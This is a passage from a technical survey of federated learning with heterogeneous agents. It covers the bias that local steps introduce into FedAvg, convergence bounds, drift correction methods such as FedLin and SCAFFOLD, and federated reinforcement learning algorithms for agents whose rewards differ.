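| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.156 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.994 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.908 | 2 |
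| Very many | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |

With one local step, C has three times the weight of any other agent because its loss is three times as steep. With more steps, C soon reaches its own optimum and stops there, while the others keep moving toward theirs. As the number of local steps grows, what each agent sends approaches its own optimum, and the server's result approaches the unweighted mean of those optima.

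When agents have different goals, this error benefits some of them at the expense of others. In the shared spam filter, C's loss penalizes a deviation three times as heavily as the others' losses do. Raising H from 1 to 10 to save bandwidth nearly erases the effect of that difference on the shared model. C's loss rises from 3.69 to 5.58, while the losses of A, B and D all fall.

The bias appears only when both the optima and the curvatures differ. If C's curvature were 2 like the others', all weights would be equal for every H, and training would stop at 0.875, which would then be the true minimum of F.

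Differences in the curvature of the agents' losses can slow training even when the agents agree on the best model. In an example from Patel, two agents train a model with two parameters, and each agent's loss depends on a different one. With unlimited local steps, each agent gets its own parameter exactly right and leaves the other unchanged, so averaging removes only half of the error per round. The server could finish in one round by doubling the average update, but Patel also constructs cases that no server step size fixes. Changing the server's step size also can't correct a biased stopping point, because the agents' updates cancel out there and rescaling them has no effect.

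Equal curvatures rule out bias only when the losses are quadratic. *What's in a Smoothness Constant?* (Patel, Stich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents whose losses are g(x) + ζx and g(x) − ζx, where g curves half as much to the left of zero as to the right. Both agents have the same curvature at every x, and their average loss, g, is lowest at zero. But local steps take them to opposite sides of zero, where the curvatures differ. With curvatures of 1 and 2 and ζ = 1, many local steps take one agent to −1 and the other to 0.5, so the server's average is −0.25.

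Agents that run different numbers of local steps also get different weights. Training stops at 1.44 if C takes ten steps per round and the others take one, and at 0.77 if C takes one and the others take ten. So an agent with a faster machine has more influence on the model. FedNova, a variant of FedAvg, divides each update by the agent's number of steps, but Mitra and colleagues prove that it can still minimise the wrong objective. When C takes ten steps, FedNova stops at 0.71. C's first step covers 60% of the way to its optimum and the other nine only 40%, so dividing by ten shrinks its update too much.

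### Optimisation, noise and drift

Theorems about FedAvg usually bound the remaining error by a sum of terms, each with its own cause. For strongly convex quadratics and a step size below 1/L, Patel proves that after T rounds the expected squared distance from x∞ is at most

(1 − ημ)^(2HT) · ‖x_0 − x∞‖² + ησ²/(μN)

Here x_0 is the starting model, the curvature of every agent's loss lies between μ and L, and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the gradient estimates. The distance between x∞ and the minimum of F is an additional error.

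The *optimisation term*, on the left, measures how much of the initial distance remains. It shrinks with every local step, so FedAvg needs few rounds to converge. This shrinking depends on strong convexity, because an agent makes no progress in a direction where its loss is flat.

The *noise term* comes from computing gradients on random samples of data. Its formula holds if the gradient estimates are right on average and the agents' errors are independent. With σ² = 4 and η = 0.1, noise leaves the four agents at a mean squared distance of at most 0.05 from x∞. More agents or larger samples lower this bound.

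The *drift term* is the gap between x∞ and the minimum. In the example with ten local steps, it is 0.34, and its square, 0.117, is more than twice the noise. Adding data does not remove the drift if it comes from differences in the agents' goals.

For non-convex losses, the standard guarantee is a small gradient of F. Suppose that each agent's loss is L-smooth, gradients are exact, and the agents satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity. If ηHL · √(1 + B²) is at most 1/4, then the average of ‖∇F(x_t)‖² over T rounds of FedAvg is at most

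3 · (F(x_0) − F*)/(ηHT) + (ηHLG)²

The proof compares FedAvg with one large step of size ηH on F. The agents compute most of their gradients at points away from the shared model, and smoothness limits the resulting error to L times the distance. That distance is roughly ηH times the length of the agent's gradient. The dissimilarity assumption bounds the average squared length of these gradients by G² + (1 + B²) · ‖∇F(x_t)‖². The condition on the step size keeps the ‖∇F(x_t)‖² term smaller than the round's progress, which leaves the G² term as drift. Random gradients add a noise term of order ηLσ²/N and a smaller contribution to drift.

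Raising ηH reduces the optimisation term but increases the drift term in proportion to (ηH)². The bound is smallest when ηH is proportional to T^(−1/3), and it then falls as T^(−2/3), compared with 1/T for gradient descent on F.

Such bounds are more useful for choosing settings than for predicting the error. For the four agents with η = 0.001 and H = 10, the drift term is 0.038, but the squared gradient where training actually stops is 0.0004.

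### How different the agents may be

A uniform cap on dissimilarity, with B = 0, fails even in the two-agent example of Allouah and colleagues. Each agent has one record, an input a and a target b, and the loss ½(θa − b)², where θ is the only parameter. The record (1, 0) gives the gradient θ, while (0, 1) gives zero because the model predicts zero whatever θ is.

One agent's gradient is θ and the other's is 0, so the average is θ/2 and each gradient is |θ|/2 away from it. The spread is therefore θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed cap once |θ| is large enough. The agents' goals still do not conflict, because θ = 0 is best for one and the other is indifferent. The (G, B) form lets the spread grow with the squared average gradient, which here is also θ²/4, so it holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

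Patel proves that a uniform cap can hold for quadratics only if all agents have the same curvature matrix. FedAvg has no bias in that case, by the formula for x∞, so a theorem that assumes the cap does not apply to quadratic federations in which local steps move the stopping point. The cap also excludes agents that attach different importance to the same error, because their curvatures differ.

The (G, B) form covers these agents but does not separate the causes of drift. Suppose four other agents all have curvature 3, and their optima are placed so that their gradients at 1.25 are 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5, as in the example. G² would have to be at least 7.25 in both federations, but the one with equal curvatures would stop at 1.25 for any number of local steps.

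Recent work therefore adds a direct measure of how much the curvatures differ. Patel and colleagues assume a constant τ such that, for all x and y,

(1/N) · Σ ‖[∇F_i(x) − ∇F_i(y)] − [∇F(x) − ∇F(y)]‖² ≤ τ² · ‖x − y‖²

The quantity τ compares how much each agent's gradient changes between two models with how much the average gradient changes. If all agents have the same curvature, τ is zero no matter how far apart their optima are. For the four agents, τ² = 3.

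Let ζ² be the mean squared gradient at the minimum of F, and d the distance from the starting model to that minimum. For convex losses and a suitable step size, Patel and colleagues prove that the expected excess loss of FedAvg is, up to constants, at most the sum of these terms:

| Term | Source |
|---|---|
| L · d²/(HT) | Optimisation |
| σ · d/√(NHT) | Noise |
| (L · σ² · d⁴)^(1/3) / (H^(1/3) · T^(2/3)) | Drift caused by noise |
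| (L · ζ² · d⁴)^(1/3) / T^(2/3) | Drift from agents' gradients at the minimum |
| (L · τ²)^(1/3) · d² / T^(2/3) | Drift from different curvatures |

H does not appear in the last two rows, so extra local steps cannot reduce them.

The alternative to local steps is *mini-batch SGD*. Agents compute the same number of gradient estimates per round, but all at the shared model, and the server takes one step along their average. The error is of order L · d²/T + σ · d/√(NHT), however much the agents differ. Local steps give the better guarantee when H is large, noise is moderate, τ is below about L/√T, and ζ is below about L · d/√T. If we ignore constants, the four agents meet the conditions on τ and ζ only when the run lasts at most about eight rounds. This agrees with the table of stopping points, where local steps make quick early progress but then keep the model away from the minimum.

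Earlier theorems that favoured local steps for general convex losses relied on the uniform cap. Patel also showed in 2025 that limiting the gradients at the minimum is not enough alone, as the example with a shared optimum suggests. The 2026 proof avoids the cap by bounding dissimilarity only at the models that training passes through. Without noise, its upper bound matches a lower bound in most cases, so a better proof could not improve the guarantee much. Results for particular losses may be more favourable. *Local Steps Speed Up Local GD for Heterogeneous Distributed Logistic Regression* (2025) reports that local steps help with logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no predictions, when the agents' data differ.

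### Getting back to the minimum

An operator can detect the bias with one extra exchange. Once the model stops changing, every agent computes its gradient at that model and the server averages the gradients. The average is zero at the minimum of F. With ten local steps, the four agents stop at 0.908, where the average is −1.03.

With ten local steps per round, reducing the step size η from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the stopping point from 0.908 to 1.185, and η = 0.001 moves it to 1.243. But smaller steps also slow training. Each round removes 92% of the remaining distance at η = 0.1, 25% at 0.01 and 3% at 0.001. A single step of 0.1 per round removes 30% and has no bias, so ten steps of 0.01 are slower and less accurate while using ten times the computation. If η decreases during training, the model can reach the true minimum, but the error no longer shrinks by a constant factor each round. Mitra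 and colleagues call this the speed-accuracy conflict.

**Taking fewer local steps** per round requires more communication. The agents can avoid some of it by starting with many local steps per round and ending with one. From x = 0, one round of ten steps takes the four agents to 0.835, which would take about three rounds of FedSGD. One step per round then brings them to 1.25.

FedProx keeps each agent's model close to the shared one by adding a penalty of (ρ/2) · ‖y − x‖² to the agent's loss, where y is its local model and x is the model it received. With very many local steps, agent i's weight becomes c_i/(c_i + ρ). For the four agents, ρ = 2 moves the stopping point from 0.875 to 1, and ρ = 10 moves it to 1.14. With ρ = 10, each round removes only 22% of the remaining distance to the stopping point, less than one step of FedSGD removes. With only two local steps, the penalty can increase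 the bias. In a two-agent example from Mitra and colleagues, the error is 94η/(3 · (6 − η(5 + 3ρ))), which grows with ρ.

**Drift correction.** FedLin, the algorithm of Mitra and colleagues, changes the direction of the local steps so that the agents no longer head for their own optima:

1. The server sends the shared model x and the average gradient ∇F(x).
2. Each agent starts from y = x and takes local steps y ← y − η · (∇F_i(y) − ∇F_i(x) + ∇F(x)).
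3. The agents send their models, and the server averages them and sends back the result.
4. The agents compute their gradients at the new model and send them to the server, which averages them for the next round.

At y = x, the two gradients of the agent's own loss cancel, so its first step follows the gradient of F. Later steps use the agent's own loss only to estimate how the gradient has changed between x and y. If x already minimizes F, ∇F(x) is zero and no agent moves.

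Suppose each agent takes two local steps from x = 0 with η = 0.1. The average gradient is −3.75, so all four agents first move to 0.375. A, B and D then reach 0.675, and C reaches 0.525. Their average is 0.6375, the same point two rounds of FedSGD would reach. With ten local steps per round, the model comes within 0.01 of 1.25 in three rounds.

Mitra and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex losses and exact gradients, each round multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − μ/(6L). For non-convex losses, the smallest squared gradient norm over T rounds is at most 52L/T times the total fall in F. The proofs assume no limit on dissimilarity between agents. Agents may take different numbers of local steps, provided each sets its step size in inverse proportion to that number.

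FedLin's main drawback is that each round needs two exchanges instead of one. The three rounds in the example therefore take six exchanges, which is still fewer than FedSGD's 14. All agents must also take part in both exchanges. If they compress their gradients by sending only the largest entries, FedLin is guaranteed only to come within some distance of the minimum, and that distance grows with how much the agents differ. Clipping updates to protect privacy can also introduce bias.

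The guarantee also requires small local steps, of size 1/(6LH), which is 1/360 for the four agents with H = 10. That is far below the 0.1 that worked well, but larger steps are risky when curvatures differ more. If A, B and D had curvature 1 and C had curvature 9, the average curvature would still be 3, but with very many local steps, each round of FedLin would overshoot and end a third further from the minimum than it started.

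With steps that small, extra local work brings no guaranteed gain in speed. A better analysis would not remove this limit, because Mitra and colleagues prove that for two agents they construct, the excess loss after T rounds is at least e^(−4T) times its initial value, however many local steps the agents take. This holds even though the agents' losses are quadratic and share a minimum. Drift correction makes training stop at the right point, but an operator has to test whether it also saves rounds.

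SCAFFOLD, an earlier method, avoids computing fresh gradients at the shared model. Each agent keeps a correction h_i from the previous round and steps along ∇F_i(y) − h_i + h, where h is the average of the agents' corrections. Because the corrections are out of date, agents can move away from the minimum even after the shared model has reached it, and later rounds have to bring them back. Agents also have to store their corrections between rounds, which suits a few hospitals better than millions of phones that may each take part only once.

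### Estimating G and B from a training log

A federation can estimate its dissimilarity from gradients that the agents compute at the same shared model:

1. At the start of a round, before any local steps, each agent computes its gradient at the shared model.
2. The server obtains the average gradient and the average of the agents' squared gradient lengths.
3. It records m, the squared length of the average gradient, and s, the average squared length minus m. This s is the spread on the left of the dissimilarity inequality.
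4. After several rounds, it chooses G² and B² so that s ≤ G² + B² · m holds in every round.

Steps 2 and 3 use only sums over the agents, so secure aggregation can hide the individual gradients. The agents still have to report honestly.

For the four agents running FedSGD from x = 0, the log looks like this:

| Shared model | m | s | G² needed if B² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.06 | 23.19 | 9.13 |
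| 0.375 | 6.89 | 17.42 | 10.53 |
| 0.6375 | 3.38 | 13.89 | 10.51 |
| 0.821 | 1.65 | 11.66 | 10.01 |
| 1.25 (limit) | 0 | 7.25 | 7.25 |

The estimate from the training log is G² = 10.53, but the inequality holds everywhere only if G² is at least 10.625. The inequality is tightest at x = 0.5, which training skipped. Other pairs of G² and B² also work. With B² = 2, a G² of 8.6 is enough, and no choice of B² allows G² below 7.25. The choice matters because a larger B also lowers the share of malicious agents that a robust method can tolerate.

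A log covers only the models that training has visited. If the same agents start from x = 3, the spread never exceeds 7.25, and the log is consistent with a uniform cap (B = 0), even though no such cap exists for these agents. The estimate is therefore useful for explaining a finished run, but a new run from another starting point may need larger constants.

When the losses are convex, Allouah and colleagues give values of G² and B² that hold for every model. G² is twice the mean squared gradient at the minimum, and B² is 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the largest smoothness constant among the agents and μ is the strong convexity of the average objective. For the four agents, this gives G² = 14.5 and B² = 3. These values are safe but loose, since with B² = 3, a G² of 8.1 would be enough.

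The server already has the ordinary FedAvg updates, but because agents take multiple local steps, dividing those updates by ηH underestimates the differences that the operator wants to measure. At x = 1.25 with ten local steps, this method estimates C's gradient as −0.75 instead of −4.5, and the spread as 0.48 instead of 7.25.

Sampling noise has the opposite effect, because agents with identical goals still compute different gradients from different random samples. Each agent can correct for this by computing two gradients from separate samples. The inner product of the two equals, on average, the squared length of the true gradient. The server estimates m in the same way, by taking the inner product of the two average gradients.

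The same log gives an estimate of τ. Between x = 0 and x = 0.375, the gradients of A, B and D change by 0.75 and C's changes by 2.25. The changes have a variance of 0.42, and dividing by 0.375² gives τ² = 3. For quadratics with one parameter, two rounds give the exact value. If τ is close to zero, the operator can use more local steps with little risk of bias. If it is large, the agents' gradients at the minimum determine how much harm those steps do.

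### What reaching the minimum means for each agent

Training can converge to the minimum of F and still produce a model that does not lie between the agents' optima. Patel gives an example with two parameters and two agents, whose optima are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Both optima set the second parameter to zero, but the average of the two losses is lowest at (−1/3, 1/3), because the parameters interact differently in each loss. With more agents and parameters, the minimum of the average can lie much further from zero than any agent's own optimum.

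In the four-agent example, an algorithm that converges perfectly brings the model to 1.25. Agent C's loss there is 3.69, compared with 2 if it trains alone, and its gradient is still −4.5. Removing the drift still helps C, because with ten local steps the model would settle at 0.908, where C's loss is 5.58. The other three agents have lower losses at 0.908, so they have a reason to vote for ten local steps.

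## Sharing experience between reinforcement learning agents with different rewards

Reinforcement learning trains agents to make decisions in sequence. An agent's model chooses its actions, and those actions determine which data arrive next, so the data change with the model, unlike in the federations described so far. Agents can also choose whether to share facts about how the world responds to an action or conclusions about which actions are good, and only the conclusions depend on the agent's reward.

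### States, rewards and regret

*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard model, the *Markov decision process*. At each step, an agent observes the *state* s, takes an *action* a and receives a *reward* r(s, a). The state then changes to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), where P is the *transition kernel*. The agent's *policy* π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. For a vehicle in a city, the state is its location, an action is a turn, the transition kernel describes where each turn leads, and the reward depends on the destination.

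The *value* of a policy from a state s is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r(s_0, a_0) + γ · r(s_1, a_1) + γ² · r(s_2, a_2) + …], starting from s_0 = s

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses over all its training episodes because it does not yet follow its own best policy.

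In this section, agents have different goals when their reward functions r differ. Agents with different transition kernels P face different environments but may still have the same goal.

Reinforcement learning is harder than supervised learning because a policy changes the data it is trained on. After each parameter update, old records describe situations that the new policy may no longer reach, so an agent needs fresh experience to estimate its gradient. A vehicle that always takes the motorway also never learns that a side street is faster. Agents therefore have to *explore* by trying actions that currently look worse. In a federation with one shared policy, other agents' goals influence which situations an agent encounters.

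### One policy for several environments

A single agent always has a best policy that picks one fixed action in each state, and that policy is best wherever the agent starts. When agents in different environments share a policy, neither property is guaranteed.

*Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that have the same rewards but different transitions. There may be no single policy that is best in all their environments, and the policy with the best average performance across them can depend on where the agents start. Suppose two agents have different best actions in some state X. If only one of them can reach X from the starting point, the best shared policy takes that agent's best action there. Changing the starting point so that only the other agent can reach X therefore changes the best policy.

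Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2025), in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments*, found that the best shared policy may have to act at random or change over time. A small example shows both. Two agents are each in a room with a left and a right door. The first agent gets out through the left door and the second through the right, while the wrong door leads back into the same room. The reward for getting out is 1, and each failed attempt reduces it by 10%.

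| Shared policy | First agent | Second agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Toss a coin at every attempt | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Left first, then right | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Each agent uses its own best policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These complications arise because the agents' transitions differ. If agents differ only in their rewards, the average of their values is the value of their average reward in one ordinary environment, so a policy that takes a fixed action in each state can maximize it, though that policy may still suit none of the agents.

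Jin and colleagues also give an algorithm, QAvg, in which agents update tables of action values and the server averages the tables. It converges to the best policy for an *imaginary environment* whose transition probabilities are the average of the real ones. In the imaginary version of the two rooms, each door works half the time, so both doors are equally good. QAvg can therefore converge as guaranteed and still leave the agents with "always left", the worst policy in the table. Jin and colleagues state that a policy's value in the imaginary environment is a lower bound on its average value in the real ones, but this example contradicts them, since "always left" is worth 0.91 in the imaginary environment and averages 0.50 in the real ones. Their other bound, which limits the gap between the two values based on how much the transition probabilities differ, is the one to rely on.

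Convergence is also harder to prove. The proof for FedSGD used the fact that the gradient is large wherever the loss is still high. A single agent's value satisfies a weaker version of this inequality, but Labbi and colleagues give a counterexample in which the average over agents does not. They instead use the individual agents' inequalities to prove that FedPG, which is FedAvg applied to policies, converges to a near-optimal average value, with a gap that grows with the differences between agents. They measure this gap from the average value that the agents would reach if each used its own best policy. In the two rooms, that average is 1, while FedPG, which learns a policy that does not change over time, cannot get above 0.91.

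### Federated SARSA

SARSA is a standard method for learning action values while acting on them. Its name lists the data it uses in each update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Mangold, Berthier and Moulines (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents*, analyse a federated version for agents that may differ in both transitions and rewards. A list of features φ(s, a) describes each state and action, and the estimated action value is the inner product Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ, where θ holds the shared parameters. A round has three steps:

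1. The server sends θ to all N agents. They all use the same policy, which picks action a with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)).
2. Each agent follows this policy for H steps. At every step it computes its prediction error, δ = r(s, a) + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), and changes its copy of θ by η · δ · φ(s, a).
3. The server averages the agents' parameters and, if the result lies outside a fixed bounded set, moves it to the nearest point inside.

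Two numbers measure how much the agents differ. ε_r is the largest difference between two agents' rewards for the same state and action. ε_p is the largest *total variation distance* between their next-state distributions. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event.

Training converges to the parameters θ* at which the agents' expected updates cancel out:

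(1/N) · Σ [A_i(θ*) · θ* + b_i(θ*)] = 0

Here b_i is the average of φ(s, a) · r_i(s, a), and the matrix A_i is the average of φ(s, a) · (γφ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a))ᵀ. Both averages are over the experience that agent i would collect under the policy given by θ*, so the solution has to be consistent with the data its own policy generates.

If every state-action pair has its own parameter, θ* is what SARSA would learn in a blended environment, where each agent's transitions and rewards in a state are weighted in proportion to how often that agent visits the state. An agent that rarely reaches a state therefore has little influence on the shared policy there.

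Mangold and colleagues bound the squared distance from θ* after T rounds. If agents begin each round with their usual mix of states, four errors remain:

| Source of error | How it depends on the settings | Do more agents reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance still to cover | Shrinks by a constant factor each round | No |
| Sampling noise | Proportional to η/N | Yes |
| Correlation between successive steps | Proportional to η² | No |
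| Drift from local steps | Proportional to η² · (H − 1)² · ε_p² · (ε_p‖θ*‖ + ε_r)² | No |

If sampling noise is the main source of error, each of 100 agents needs only a hundredth of the experience that one agent would need alone for the same accuracy. This speed-up stops once the number of agents is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the target error, because the correlation between an agent's successive steps then sets the limit.

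Drift disappears if the agents take one step per round, or if they have the same transitions, even when their rewards differ. Identical transitions remove drift in the same way as equal curvatures did for quadratic losses.

In an earlier analysis, *Finite-Time Analysis of On-Policy Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also found that more agents reduce the noise, but they could prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, with a bias that persisted even with one local step. Their agents change policy after every step, whereas Mangold and colleagues keep the policy fixed between rounds. The earlier analysis also measured distance from the solution for an averaged environment, to which federated SARSA does not converge. Measuring from θ* instead removes the bias from the theorem, but it brings the shared policy no closer to the best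 policy for any individual agent.

In the simulations, half the agents had one random environment with ten states and three actions, and the other half had another. The error relative to θ* became small with 1 or 100 local steps per round, but not with 10,000. The error relative to the averaged environment's solution stayed large throughout. A neural network test used identical copies of a pole-balancing task, so it is not evidence about agents with different rewards.

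**A condition on the policy.** The proof requires that the policy respond only weakly to changes in the estimated values:

β ≤ a / (80 · G · |A| · τ)

Here |A| is the number of actions, τ is how long the starting state keeps affecting later states, G bounds the size of an update, and a measures how strongly the updates pull θ towards θ*. In an environment with ten states, three actions and one parameter per state-action pair, a can be at most 1/30. With γ = 0.9, G is at least 2.9. Even if τ is only one step, β can be at most about 0.00005. Action values lie between 0 and 10, so the best action can be at most 0.05% more likely than the worst. The theorem therefore covers only policies that choose actions almost at random. Without such a condition, SARSA may never converge, and existing theory shows only that its parameters stay within a bounded region.

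Mangold and colleagues prove that the distance between the shared parameters θ* and the parameters agent i would learn alone is at most proportional to (1 + τ) · (ε_p‖θ*‖ + ε_r). The shared solution is therefore close to each agent's own when the agents are similar, but it may not be optimal for any of them when they differ. Suppose two agents have the same transitions, and one receives 1 − r whenever the other would receive r. Every action then has the same average reward, so the shared policy chooses at random. Training converges without drift and benefits from both agents' data, but the resulting policy is useless to both.

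### Sharing transitions and keeping goals local

Two vehicles with different destinations can still tell each other where a road leads. Woo, Joshi and Chi (2026), in *Exploration via Exploitation*, build on this idea for agents that have the same transitions but arbitrary rewards. The agents pool their counts of what happened after each action, and each uses the resulting map of the world to plan for itself. Their algorithm, PF-UCBVI, divides training into episodes of H steps, so H no longer stands for local steps. Every agent starts with the highest possible value for every action, and each episode then goes as follows:

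1. Each agent takes the actions with the highest estimated values under its own rewards.
2. The server adds up how often the agents took action a in state s at step h, written n(s, a), and how often this led to each next state s′. It divides the counts to estimate the transition probabilities P̂, and sends the estimates and n(s, a) to the agents.
3. Each agent plans backwards from the last step of the episode, using its own reward r_m and an exploration bonus B_m:

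Q_m(s, a) = r_m(s, a) + B_m(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · V_m(s′)

V_m(s′) is the highest action value in the next state, and the agent caps Q_m at the most reward it could still collect. The bonus raises the estimates for rarely tried actions above what the data alone would give. It shrinks as n(s, a) grows, and part of it also depends on how much the agent's own value varies between the possible next states, so an agent has less reason to explore an action if all its likely outcomes are equally good for it.

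Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, K the number of episodes and M the number of agents. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the main term of each agent's average regret is

√(SAKH³/M)

With 100 agents, the bound on each agent's regret is a tenth of what it would be for one agent, whatever the rewards. Each agent needs a hundredth as many episodes to bring its average regret per episode down to a given level. The bound has no term for differences between goals because they do not make the transition counts less accurate.

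The full bound has two more terms per agent, S²AH³/M and SAH². SAH² does not shrink as agents join, so the tenfold improvement applies only to long runs. The main term is larger than SAH² once the number of episodes, K, exceeds about SAHM, which is about 20,000 with 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and 100 agents.

Woo and colleagues tested the algorithm in random environments of this size over 1,500 episodes. Each agent received a reward of 1 for three randomly chosen combinations of state, action and step out of 200, and 0 for the rest. They compared PF-UCBVI with Fed-UCBVI, which learns a single policy to maximize average value, and with their own PF-EFVI, which has no exploration bonus. The table gives average regret per agent.

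| Agents | PF-UCBVI | PF-EFVI | Fed-UCBVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8 | 205.4 | 107.0 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 744.9 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 1,162.7 |

Whether sharing helped or harmed the agents depended on what they shared. With 16 agents, those using PF-UCBVI had almost no regret in the final episode, while those with a common policy still had a regret of 0.77. This test puts common policies at a disadvantage, because each agent has three random targets and so has little in common with the others.

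The tested algorithm also differs from the one in the theorem because Woo and colleagues multiplied the bonus by 0.00001, a value they chose on a separate environment. Without this scaling, the bonus for an action would exceed the highest possible value until the agents had tried that action about 20,000 times in the same state and step. A single agent in this experiment acts 1,500 times at each step of the episode, so it would have explored for the entire run. The experiment is therefore good evidence for pooling transitions, but weaker evidence for the exact guarantee.

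### Letting different goals do the exploring

Exploration can cause harm, for example when a robot might break something or a patient might receive a worse treatment. PF-EFVI follows the same steps as PF-UCBVI but omits the bonus and starts with all values at zero. Each agent takes the actions that look best for its own goal. If the goals are different enough, the agents together still try everything.

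When two agents reach a fork with one road to Y1 and the other to Y2, and each wants to reach a different destination, they choose different roads as long as they use the same map, even if the map is wrong about which road goes where. Both roads get tested, and the shared map improves. Both roads can also get tested if the agents prefer different actions for their own sake, wherever those actions lead.

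The *reward-diversity assumption* makes this precise. For any estimate of the transitions, right or wrong, let every agent follow the policy that looks best under its own rewards. Averaged over agents, the probability of visiting each reachable state and taking each action there must be at least λ > 0 at every step. The bound on average regret per agent is then of order

(H⁵ · log K)/(M · λ) · (average of 1/Δ_m)

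plus smaller terms. Δ_m is the smallest amount by which a wrong action is worse than the best one for agent m. Regret grows only with the logarithm of K, compared with √K for PF-UCBVI, but the bound is meaningless if λ is zero.

With one or four agents, that happened in every environment. An agent that always takes the action it estimates to be best covers only one action per state and step, unless there is a tie. Four such agents can cover four actions only if each chooses a different action in every state and at every step. In the runs with one agent, PF-EFVI often stayed stuck with a bad policy, and its regret was more than twice that of PF-UCBVI. With 16 or more agents, λ was positive and the two algorithms performed about equally well. With 128 agents, PF-EFVI had the lower regret because it did not spend early episodes exploring.

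Adding agents does not help exploration if they all have the same reward. Woo and colleagues compared 64 agents with identical rewards to 64 agents with independently drawn rewards. The agents with identical rewards kept returning to the same few states, while the others spread their visits almost evenly.

An operator cannot check the assumption in advance without knowing all the agents' rewards, but can watch the pooled counts during training. If the counts for some reachable actions stay at zero, PF-UCBVI is the safer choice. PF-EFVI is also less cautious than its description suggests. All values start at zero, so every action ties and the agents act at random in the first episode. Later, they still take harmful actions if the map wrongly makes those actions look good. Anyone worried about safety needs separate limits on what the agents may do.

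### Where pooled counts mislead

Both algorithms assume that the agents have the same transitions. If the transitions differ, more data will not correct the resulting error. Suppose both agents in the two rooms try each door equally often. The pooled counts then show that each door works half the time, so neither agent learns which door is its own. With only its own counts, each agent would have known after one attempt.

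Each agent can test whether its transitions differ from the others' by comparing its own transition frequencies with the pooled ones, at least for actions it has taken often. If the agents fall into groups with similar transitions, they can pool within each group. *Federated Learning for Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Wang, 2024) gives such a method for linear systems. Each agent alternates between estimating which group it belongs to and how its system behaves, and the server combines the estimates within each group. Under mild assumptions, the method identifies the groups correctly, and the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the size of the group.

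The theorems also assume that each agent acts in its own copy of the environment. Vehicles in the same city break this assumption if they cause traffic jams, because the outcome of taking a road then depends on how many other vehicles take it. A map that the agents learned under their old policies may be wrong once they all start using it.

The second premise is **known rewards**. A vehicle's destination is usually known, but a recommendation system has to learn what its user likes. If agents have to learn unrelated rewards, each needs its own experience to do so, and the amount it needs does not fall as others join. In the extreme case of one-step episodes, transition counts are worthless because there are no later states to plan for. How much sharing helps therefore depends on whether an agent is mainly uncertain about how the world works or about its own reward.

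The third premise is that agents **report their counts honestly**. False reports can distort every agent's map at once. Even truthful counts may reveal where an agent has been and what it was looking for.

The server needs a separate count for every combination of state, action, step and next state. This is practical for a small table but not for camera images, where an agent may never see the same state twice.

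### A shared starting point for personal policies

When there are too many states to list individually, agents can share most of a neural network and still learn different policies. Jin and colleagues let each agent keep a small private layer that describes its environment, while the server averages the rest. A new agent then has to fit only the private layer. This resembles MELLODDY's shared trunk, except that the private part describes the agent's environment rather than its prediction tasks.

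Another option is to train a shared policy that is easy to adapt. Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026), in *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, maximise

F(θ) = (1/N) · Σ J_i(θ + α · ∇J_i(θ))

J_i(θ) is agent i's expected total reward under policy parameters θ. The formula evaluates θ by each agent's expected total reward after it takes one gradient step of size α on its own reward. With α = 0, this is the ordinary average objective.

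In the Per-FedAvg-PG algorithm, each agent runs the shared policy and uses the results to take a trial step. It then collects new experience with the adapted policy to find out which change to the starting policy would have helped, and makes that change. After several such updates, it sends its parameters to the server, which averages them with those of the other agents. When training ends, each agent takes one last step on its own reward and keeps the resulting policy.

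The convergence theorem needs no separate assumption about how similar the agents are, because bounded rewards and a smooth class of policies already limit the length of every agent's gradient. This limit implies the uniform cap on dissimilarity, which fails for most quadratic losses. But the limit is loose. With a separate parameter for each state and action, rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, it allows gradients of length 200, although the total reward never exceeds 10. The theorem also guarantees only that the average gradient of F becomes small, so some agents' adapted policies may still be poor.

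Computing the exact gradient of F requires the curvature of each agent's reward, which takes a lot of computation to estimate. A simpler version omits the curvature, but it can stop at a point where the true gradient is still of order α, unless the agents have the same curvature there.

Beikmohammadi and colleagues first tested the method on eight agents in a 5 × 5 grid, each with a different target cell. A shared policy reached an average value of about 0.49, which rose to 0.68 when each agent adapted the policy with one local step. Training the shared policy as a starting point for that step gave 0.73 with the version that needs less computation and 0.79 with the exact one. Most of the gain came from the local step, which any federation can try without changing its training.

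In a second test, six agents trained a small neural network to navigate to different points on an arc, and three new agents with other targets on the same arc then used the network. The new agents scored 1.53 without adaptation and 1.94 after one adaptation step based on 200 trial runs, compared with 0.27 for acting at random. A step based on 20 runs was too noisy to help. An agent starting from scratch needed about 2,000 runs to match the unadapted network.

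Training the shared policy took 90,000 runs. If it saves each new agent about 2,000 runs, about 45 new agents would have to join before their savings alone equaled the runs used for training. All the targets lay in the same general direction, so the results don't show how well the method works for agents with opposing goals.

### What to share

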